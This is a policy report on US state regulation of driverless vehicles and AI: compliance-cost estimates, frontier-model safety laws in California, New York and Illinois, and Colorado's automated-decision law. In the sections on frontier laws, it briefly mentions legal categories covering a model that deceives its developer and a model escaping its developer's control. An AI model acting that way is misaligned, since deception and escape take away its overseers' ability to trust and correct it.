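A bill on driverless trucks did much better. In May, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a large highway bill. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that it would also confirm that existing federal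 preemption of state truck safety laws covers automated trucks. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported that in July the committee's chairman did not expect the full House to vote until after the August recess.

Trucks routinely cross state lines, and federal law already limits what states can require of them. Robotaxis usually stay within one metropolitan area, so their operators have less need for a national rule. These differences may explain why preemption caused less conflict in the truck bill.

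### Are driverless cars safer under stricter state rules?

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo researchers, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas. It covered 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human behind the wheel through January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The data on human drivers came from police crash records, which the researchers adjusted for unreported injuries and for where Waymo drives.

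Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but this estimate is less certain because such crashes are rare. Waymo has an interest in the results, but it publishes the data so that others can check its work.

The study compares Waymo with human drivers, not strict states with lax ones, and its data would not allow a fair test of state rules. Waymo used much the same technology in all four cities, so differences in results between cities could come from traffic, weather or road design. Waymo may also be unusually careful, and its cars might be safe under strict or lax rules.

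Federal crash counts don't settle the matter either. Companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California by June 2026, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. California's total is nearly six times that of Texas, but companies have also driven much more in California. A fair comparison needs the number of miles each company drove in each state, with and without a safety driver. California now collects mileage for both testing and commercial service, but Texas does not require mileage data for authorization. The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to report mileage to NHTSA every quarter, which could make this comparison possible if they broke the figures down by state.

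### Which predictions came true

Arizona and Texas competed for companies, and Uber's move shows that at least one company responded. A race to the bottom also requires rival states to weaken their own rules in response, and California did loosen some of its restrictions. Its 2015 draft rules would have required a licensed driver in every car, but its final 2018 rules did not. It also lifted its ban on heavy vehicles after driverless trucks were already running in Texas. Competition may have contributed to both decisions, but the technology had also improved, and California attached safety conditions each time. Texas then tightened its rules after it already had the industry it wanted.

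It is also unclear whether residents wanted stricter rules than they got. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for regulation, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll was national, so it cannot show what people in Arizona or Texas would give up for such requirements.

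The California effect was weak. Texas adopted a requirement for state permission but not California's requirements for test miles and detailed reports. Companies also have little reason to follow all of California's rules elsewhere, since they can staff an emergency line or report hard braking for one state alone. Cruise's national halt was an exception, but it followed a scandal that had damaged the company everywhere.

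States made poor laboratories at first because Arizona allowed testing without recording the results. California did better, learning from Cruise that it needed penalties short of a ban and from years of disengagement reports that it needed more specific data. But California drew these lessons from its own experience, and there is little sign that Texas used them.

The patchwork prediction fits best because, after fifteen years of legislation, the two largest states still require very different evidence of safety from companies. Those differences are likely to affect trucking companies most, and more states are now regulating them. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing into regular use.

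## What differing state laws cost

A company that runs driverless trucks in both Texas and California pays lawyers and engineers to follow two sets of rules. It would pay part of that cost under a single national law too, because it would still have to do safety work. Only the rest is the cost of differing laws, and most published estimates do not separate the two amounts.

### Four kinds of difference

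People use the word "patchwork" for four situations that cost companies very different amounts.

| Situation | What the company has to do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate duties | Prepare something once and use it in each state | California and New York both require frontier developers to publish a safety framework |
| Different duties that one strict practice satisfies | Follow the strictest version | California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours |
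| Different duties that need separate work | Set up a process for each | California requires businesses to explain certain automated decisions to people who ask; Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced, called for assessments of bias |
| Contradictory duties | Sell separate versions or leave a state | None found among enacted laws |

Duplicate duties and differing deadlines add little work, though a company still has to check whether each state defines a serious incident the same way. Differing definitions can cause more trouble. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) warned that states could define "high risk" AI or a "consequential decision" in dozens of ways. A company would then need legal advice in each state just to learn whether a law covers its product.

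The claim that state AI laws directly contradict each other is harder to support. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the technology trade group CCIA, predicts that states could pass two or three AI laws a year that each conflict with another state's, but it does not name two existing laws that a company cannot obey at once.

Contradictory rules on training would do the most damage, because developers cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. But the frontier laws passed so far mainly require companies to disclose and report information, not to train models in a particular way.

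### Why bill counts mislead

Supporters of federal preemption often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures, usually from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Its tracker includes bills on the government's own use of AI, while the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI.

| Tracker | Introduced | Enacted |
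|---|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures, 2025 (to July 10) | 1,134 | 131 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | About 210 | About 20 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, 2026 (to March 20) | More than 800 | Most sessions still under way |

The 2026 figure comes from the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Many of the 20 or so laws in the Forum's count apply to companies that use AI, so even fewer place duties on AI developers.

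Even people who cite the same tracker disagree on how many state AI laws were enacted in 2025. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* gives roughly 100, CCIA gives 131, and Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in an article for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, give more than 180. Some of the gap is probably because the writers checked at different times.

A count also gives a trivial law the same weight as a demanding one. CCIA's table lists ten AI laws enacted in North Dakota in 2025 and three in California. The table stops in July, before California passed its frontier AI law, which matters more to the largest developers than all ten of North Dakota's.

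### Estimates for privacy laws

The most striking figure in this debate is $1 trillion over ten years. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, calculated it for the think tank ITIF in three steps:

1. They counted the privacy restrictions each state had passed from 2003 to 2021. They added other states' restrictions, giving more weight to states with larger consumer markets.
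2. They compared these scores with the earnings of each state's industries, on the assumption that privacy laws matter more to industries that spend heavily on software. Each additional restriction went with a 0.39% fall in earnings.
3. They assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws within 15 years, with ten restrictions in the strictest states, four in others and two in most.

In the model, the total cost is $239 billion a year once every state has a law. Of this, $112 billion comes from companies following other states' laws, which adds up to more than $1 trillion over ten years.

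ITIF's press release *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) compares the patchwork's cost with that of "a single federal law", but the model included no estimate for a federal law. A rough calculation from the model's numbers suggests that if Congress imposed ten restrictions on every state, they would cost about $310 billion a year, more than the patchwork. Two restrictions would cost about $62 billion a year. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from weaker rules rather than uniform ones.

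The model also assumes that each new restriction imposes its full cost on a company, even if the company already follows an identical one elsewhere. This assumption fits state privacy laws poorly, because most of them are based on Virginia's. ITIF's own later report (Johnson 2026) found more agreement than disagreement among these laws.

Castro and colleagues checked their result against an official estimate for California. Their model put the in-state cost of California's privacy act at $46 billion a year. The state's estimate of $55 billion was for a one-time cost, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

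Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) produced the $55 billion estimate in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* and called it a "back of the envelope" calculation. They started with a survey of companies with at least 500 employees, then assumed costs from $50,000 for the smallest firms to $2 million for the largest and applied them to 75% of California's businesses. They acknowledged that this might overstate the cost to small firms.

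In 2024, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of California's proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The total was $3.5 billion in the first year, including $835 million for automated decisions. They assumed that a programmer would need 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or about $27,342 per business at the midpoint. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy act would have to comply, so they averaged three possibilities: 25%, 50% and 100%. The calculation is

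52,326 × 58.3% × $27,342 ≈ $835 million.

The hours came largely from the researchers' own judgment, so the result is less precise than it looks.

California then narrowed the rules to cover only automated tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency also dropped separate requirements for targeted advertising and for training such tools. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), the agency estimated that narrowing the whole package cut its ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

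The agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* sets that cost against $282 billion in benefits. But the only benefit it puts in dollars is reduced cybercrime, so the figure does not show whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), an earlier memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, disputed the benefits and predicted a substantial net loss.

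Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, argued in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025) that the official cost estimates were too low. He reasonably objected to averaging in the 25% and 50% cases when the rules might apply to every business. But his totals are wrong. He used the state's inputs to put the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion, when those inputs add up to at most $3.1 billion. He also asked three chatbots to estimate, as if they were compliance officers, the hours needed. Their estimates were mostly much higher than the state's, but they are not evidence of how long the work takes.

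### Estimates for AI laws

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 because of AI regulation. The Chamber modeled the effects of applying Colorado's 2024 AI Act nationwide (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025), so the figure reflects a single strict law with no differences between states. It also depends on an assumption from a Colorado study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), which modeled a 1% rise in production costs in six industries to show what even a small burden could do. Neither organization measured what companies would spend.

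CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. Most of this, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. To get that figure, CCIA took a forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and credited the entire gain to preemption. That makes sense only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy. The other $39 billion is savings on government contracts, which CCIA calculated by assuming, without support, that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20%.

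| Estimate | Sponsor | Overlap between laws | Benefits of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues, 2022 | ITIF, which technology companies help to fund | No discount for matching duties | Not counted |
| Roland-Holst and colleagues, 2019 | California Department of Justice | Notes that companies could reuse work done for European law, but deducts nothing | Values personal data used in advertising at over $12 billion a year, but not the law's effect on it |
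| Behnke and colleagues, 2024 | California Privacy Protection Agency | Notes that following Colorado or European law would cut costs, but deducts nothing | Only reduced cybercrime has a dollar value |
| Crenshaw and Richards, 2025 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Not relevant, since one law applies everywhere | Not counted |
| CCIA, 2025 | CCIA | Assumes that state laws will increasingly conflict | Not counted |

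None of these estimates compares differing state laws with a single law of the same strictness, so they don't show what the differences themselves cost. S&P Global quotes The App Association, an industry group for app developers, as saying that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

The burden on small companies is easier to see. California's agency expects its rules to cost a small business $16,377 a year and a typical one $20,431, so the small business pays a much larger share of its revenue. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees. That is 11% of a startup's monthly budget of roughly $55,000. Making such changes for several states could quickly use up a startup's budget for the month, but the expense would be minor for a large developer.

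### Gasoline: what differences cost and what they bought

Gasoline offers better evidence because researchers can observe prices and air quality directly. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cleaner gasoline in cities with severe smog, and some states added their own requirements, so different areas used different blends. When a refinery breaks down, a city that uses an unusual blend cannot simply buy fuel from its neighbors.

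*Reformulating Competition?* (Brown, Hastings, Mansur and Villas-Boas, 2008) compared wholesale gasoline prices in cities with and without clean-fuel rules. The rules raised prices by an average of 3 cents a gallon, or $15 a year for a driver who bought 500 gallons, if sellers passed all of it on. Part of the increase reflects the cost of making cleaner fuel. But the effect varied by 8 cents a gallon among regulated cities, and the variation was related to how far the rules had cut a city off from other markets. That is direct evidence that differing rules can raise prices.

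*Clearing the Air?* (2011), by Maximilian Auffhammer and Ryan Kellogg, used readings from air pollution monitors to measure the effects of federal and California gasoline rules. The federal rules limited how easily gasoline evaporates but let refiners choose which compounds to remove. Refiners removed the cheapest, mainly butane, which contributes relatively little to ozone, and air quality did not measurably improve. California required refiners to reduce the most harmful compounds, and ozone there fell significantly.

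A single national standard based on the flexible federal rule would have made gasoline cheaper to supply, but it would have left Californians with dirtier air. AI laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks also risk giving the public less protection, because a developer can choose the commitments that are cheapest to meet.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 limited the number of state fuel blends by barring EPA from approving a new one if that would take the total above its 2004 level. As with car emissions, Congress reduced the cost of differing state rules while still allowing stricter ones.

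### The objection that one state governs everyone

Critics of state AI laws also complain that one large state can regulate the whole country. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* (2025), Rinehart predicts that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, compares state experiments to those in a chemistry lab: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Thierer told Congress that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for everyone else.

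The complaint is about democracy as well as cost. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, people in Ohio are affected by legislators they cannot vote for, and a state that wants lighter rules cannot test them.

The complaint that California is governing the nation conflicts with the complaint that companies have to follow 50 different rules. If every company follows California's rule nationwide, there is one standard, and companies do not pay for differences between states. Thierer made both complaints in the same testimony. Crenshaw and Richards also warn of a costly patchwork while writing that national companies are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws".

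Both complaints can be right, but about different rules. One large state's training rule could in practice apply to everyone, while notice rules could differ indefinitely because companies can cheaply vary their notices by state. A company might also follow New York's reporting deadline and California's disclosure practices nationwide, which would give it a single standard stricter than either legislature had chosen.

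Differing state rules and overly strict ones also call for different remedies. A federal law that copied California's rules and barred states from varying them would end the patchwork, but it would not satisfy critics who think those rules are too strict. Anyone who proposes preemption should therefore say whether they object to the differences between state rules or to their strictness.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reply that Congress should override a single outlier state only if its rule is badly designed and likely to become the national standard. Their example is Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Most experts saw no added risk in such food, about half the states were considering similar laws, and Congress replaced Vermont's rule within weeks after it took effect. In September 2025 they found that no state was close to setting national policy for AI as a whole.

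That judgment needs updating for frontier models, because three states have since passed laws on them. Frazier and Thierer accept that the New York and California laws are similar to each other and more moderate than earlier versions. The similarity weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, but not the complaint that large states set national rules. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, boasted that her state's law sets the "national standard".

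Chilson's main example, California's rules on automated decisions, is less convincing. Those rules cover how businesses use software to make decisions about Californians. A national employer can offer California applicants an explanation or an appeal without changing how it hires in Ohio, although it may find it simpler to use one process everywhere.

A model built under one state's lenient rules can also harm people in other states, who cannot vote there.

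## State laws on frontier models since 2024

The state laws on frontier models mainly address harm that crosses state borders. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 1047, none of them forbids developers to release a dangerous model.

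### What California first tried to require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, plus some expensive modified versions. It would have imposed these duties:

- **Shutdown:** before training began, a developer had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model that it controlled. The duty did not extend to copies in other people's hands.
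- **Reasonable care:** a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.
- **Audits:** from 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year.
- **Incident reports:** a developer had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident.
- **Computing providers:** a company that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify the customer and be able to cut it off.

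If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. The limit rose to 30% for later violations.

OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave a different reason for opposing it, asking whether a law should cover models based on their cost and computing power or on the actual risks they pose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

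That objection cannot fully explain the veto. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties, the heaviest of which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What survived in SB 53

SB 53 lost several provisions on its way through the legislature. In July 2025 it still required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, though the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that developers did not have to be able to do so. The final law omits the disclosure requirement. By September the bill had also lost its independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The committee (2025) explained that these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

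The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects the model from theft. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

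SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline is 12 days longer than SB 1047's, but SB 53's narrower definition of an incident probably matters more. Three of its four categories apply only after harm has occurred, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If thieves copied a frontier model but nobody had yet been hurt, SB 1047 could have required a report because the theft itself raised the risk, but SB 53 would not.

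### New York signed a strict law and then rewrote it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted a frontier-model law. The original act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

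The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced New York's act with a close copy of California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what New York gave up: the ban on risky releases, the larger fines, an annual audit and whistleblower protections. According to Cooley, the law Hochul signed in December still included the audit, while CSIS describes the audit as part of an early version and says it was dropped before signing.

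The amendment also tightened some rules. The original act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The new version lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people and added the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law also created an office in the state's financial regulator that can consider further reporting requirements (New York State Senate, 2026). New York can therefore demand more information without passing another law, a power that California did not give its own regulator.

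### Illinois brings back the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, copies most of its duties from California and New York. It also restores the annual audit that both states had dropped:

1. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor that has access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
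2. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

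Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said its main limitation is that a model could still be dangerous even if an auditor confirmed that the company had done everything its framework promised (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The audit can reveal that a company broke its promises, but it does not require better ones.

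| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train, and of some modified versions | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
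| Published safety framework | Yes, with a duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, including contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
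| Maximum main penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

Illinois's whistleblower protections mostly match California's. Both states require developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes Illinois as going further because of this requirement. California's law also lets employees who win a retaliation case recover their legal fees.

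### Why the modest bills became law

CSIS compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary industry commitments. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while those close to what leading companies already did became law. It says bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance. Once California had enacted a version that industry could accept, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect".

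The text of New York's amendment supports that account. Its opening findings repeat California's almost word for word, including the hope that AI will improve "wildfire forecasting". Its sponsor introduced it on January 8, 2026, a week after California's law took effect, so New York was imitating the law and could not have learned from its results. Imitation also fits Newsom's description of SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as reported in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

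Majorities in both the California and New York legislatures did support stricter rules. They passed bills that banned unreasonably risky releases, but the governors blocked or renegotiated them. A governor has more reason than a single legislator to worry about companies leaving. A veto after OpenAI's warning about talent is what a race to the bottom would produce. Yet Newsom later signed a frontier law when no other state had one, which a governor in such a race would have little reason to do.

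Two other bills show the same tension. Massachusetts S. 2630 resembles SB 53 and would leave audits optional. Michigan H.B. 4668 would require audits for developers that spend over $5 million on one model and over $100 million on models in a year, but it would let them decide whether and how to report incidents. Neither bill had passed by June 2026, when CSIS thought legislators might soften Michigan's audit requirement too.

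### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 315, as did Anthropic. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety. She added that California, New York and Illinois could help by adopting "aligned frameworks" that together would set a national direction. Matching state laws were the company's second choice if Congress would not provide a single standard.

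Anthropic had already published a proposal for a law requiring only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. It sent representatives to the signing of SB 315, which follows the same basic approach but adds outside audits.

Companies that already publish frameworks lose little when the law requires them to, and their large competitors must publish them too. The laws do little to keep out new competitors, because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework or pay for an audit.

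OpenAI supported the Illinois bill even though it required annual audits, so the company had changed its position on audits or wanted state laws to match enough to accept them. Its support does not mean that it had come to accept everything in SB 1047, because the Illinois bill had no shutdown duty, no ban on risky releases and much smaller fines than SB 1047.

TechNet, the trade group that had also argued for uniform privacy laws, objected to the audits. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection has some merit, since Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects few firms to qualify at first because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. But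 checking whether a company followed its own published framework is less subjective than judging whether its model is safe, and the act gives auditors until 2028 to develop their methods.

The objections did not stop the bill. It passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

### Have the laws changed what developers do?

Like Bullock, California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but it complained that some developers disclosed too little or disclosed inconsistently.

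Outside reviewers have criticized the quality of these safety practices. CSIS cites three assessments:

- SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best company a score of 34%.
- The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.
- A tracker of the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

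These scores depend on each group's idea of good practice and do not compare companies before and after SB 53, but they show that companies can publish a framework and still manage risk poorly by the reviewers' standards. SB 53 does little to prevent that, because a developer that describes its approach to all ten topics may comply even if the approach is weak.

The main change is that the promises are now enforceable. Before 2026 a developer could quietly ignore or rewrite its framework. In California it now faces a fine if it breaks its framework, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This may improve compliance, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger ones.

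The public cannot easily check how well incident reporting works. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary will contain only anonymized totals, so a low number could mean that few incidents occurred, that companies failed to report some, or that the definition of an incident excluded some.

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that choice, and that another company might have released the model. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have given a state attorney general grounds to challenge such a release in court.

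### One model for every state

Developers train one frontier model for the whole country, so under the earlier cost model they have reason to apply a strict state's rule everywhere. If an annual audit costs $20 million and training a second frontier model costs $1 billion, a developer will not train a second model to avoid the audit, no matter how small the strict state is.

A developer could instead leave Illinois to avoid the audit. The state has about 4% of the country's people, so a developer with $10 billion in American revenue might earn $400 million of it there. If the audit cost $20 million, the developer would stay as long as its Illinois profit before the audit exceeded that amount, or 5 cents on each dollar of Illinois revenue. The dollar figures are invented, but the audit would have to be extremely expensive to make leaving worthwhile for a large developer.

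The duties differ in how much they benefit people in other states. Developers publish frameworks, model reports and audit summaries on public websites, so people in other states can read them too. Incident reports go to officials in the state that requires them, and a developer could report an incident to New York within 72 hours and still take 15 days to tell California. Whistleblower protections help employees only where state law covers them.

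Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states' laws have become a national standard in practice. That is fair for the published frameworks, but California's law alone could probably have set that standard. New York mainly added faster reporting, higher fines for repeat violations and a regulator that can ask for more, and Illinois added the audit.

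The laws' similar wording also keeps compliance costs down. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the other two laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit requirement. So far, the frontier laws look much more like a shared standard than a patchwork.

### Is this a ratchet?

The enacted laws have mostly become stricter since SB 53. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines, and Illinois then added an audit requirement. But states have dropped the strongest duties. No later law revived the shutdown duty or SB 1047's rules for computing providers, and New York repealed its ban on risky releases three months after Hochul signed it.

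The veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence against the idea that state standards only ratchet upward, because the bill never set a standard that could fall. New York's amendment is stronger evidence because it removed duties from a law already signed. At most, states have begun to ratchet up disclosure requirements, but not limits on what developers may build or release.

When states copy one another's disclosure rules, the rules become harder to reverse. If California repealed SB 53, developers would still have to publish frameworks under New York's law. Illinois also tried to protect its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. Each of the three laws lets developers meet some or all of its requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's. That clause does not bind Congress, which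 could still preempt all three laws.

The Illinois legislature could also weaken or repeal the state's audit requirement before January 2028, when developers would first have to hire auditors.

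## State laws on automated decisions and chatbots

A law on automated decisions can apply to every employer, landlord and lender that uses software to choose among people. Many more businesses therefore have a reason to oppose it than to oppose the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers. Colorado passed the broadest law on automated decisions in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before any of it took effect. Over the same period, states added rules on chatbots, mainly to protect children and people at risk of suicide.

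### What Colorado's 2024 act required

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. The act applied whether or not a company meant to discriminate (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

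The act also set specific duties:

- **Developers** had to tell deployers how they had trained a system and what risk of discrimination it carried, publish a summary of how they managed such risks, and alert the state attorney general if they discovered a significant one.
- **Deployers** had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact within 90 days of deployment and every year after that, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, and let them appeal. Under certain conditions, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the program and the assessments.

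Colorado had planned to act with Connecticut. Its Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, wrote the state's AI bill with Connecticut senator James Maroney, who sponsored an identical one. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto his state's version, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Neither state could hold the other to the plan, so Rodriguez had to either drop his bill or let Colorado go first, and he chose to go ahead.

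Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but criticized its "complex compliance regime". He asked legislators to amend it before it took effect in February 2026.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session and in a special session that August, when they only postponed the law's start date to June 30, 2026. Polis then formed a working group, which released a proposal in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

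Before it did so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarizes the company's six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act would violate free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It also claimed that the act was too vague and burdened interstate commerce.

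The Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, joined the suit on April 24. It argued that companies would have to consider race to even out their systems' results, and that doing so would itself be unconstitutional discrimination. Three days later a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides. No court has ruled on the claims.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision and excludes uses such as advertising and fraud prevention.

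| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Dropped; other anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Required | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required, including discrimination risks | Kept, but shorter |
| Notice that software is involved | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
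| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Required, with the main reasons | Kept, but simpler; due within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data and human review | Required | Kept; review only where "commercially reasonable" |

Until 2030, the new law usually requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. It also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination lawsuits under other state laws. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

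Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian, applied for scientific-writing jobs at age 60 and could not get an interview. She later learned from a career coach that AI programs were rejecting her, partly for having too much experience. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* quotes her as saying that the new law "is not ideal" but would have made a difference in her case, because she could have asked for a human review. The 2024 act would also have required larger employers to check for such problems in advance. A human review can correct one applicant's rejection without revealing that the software rejects older applicants in general.

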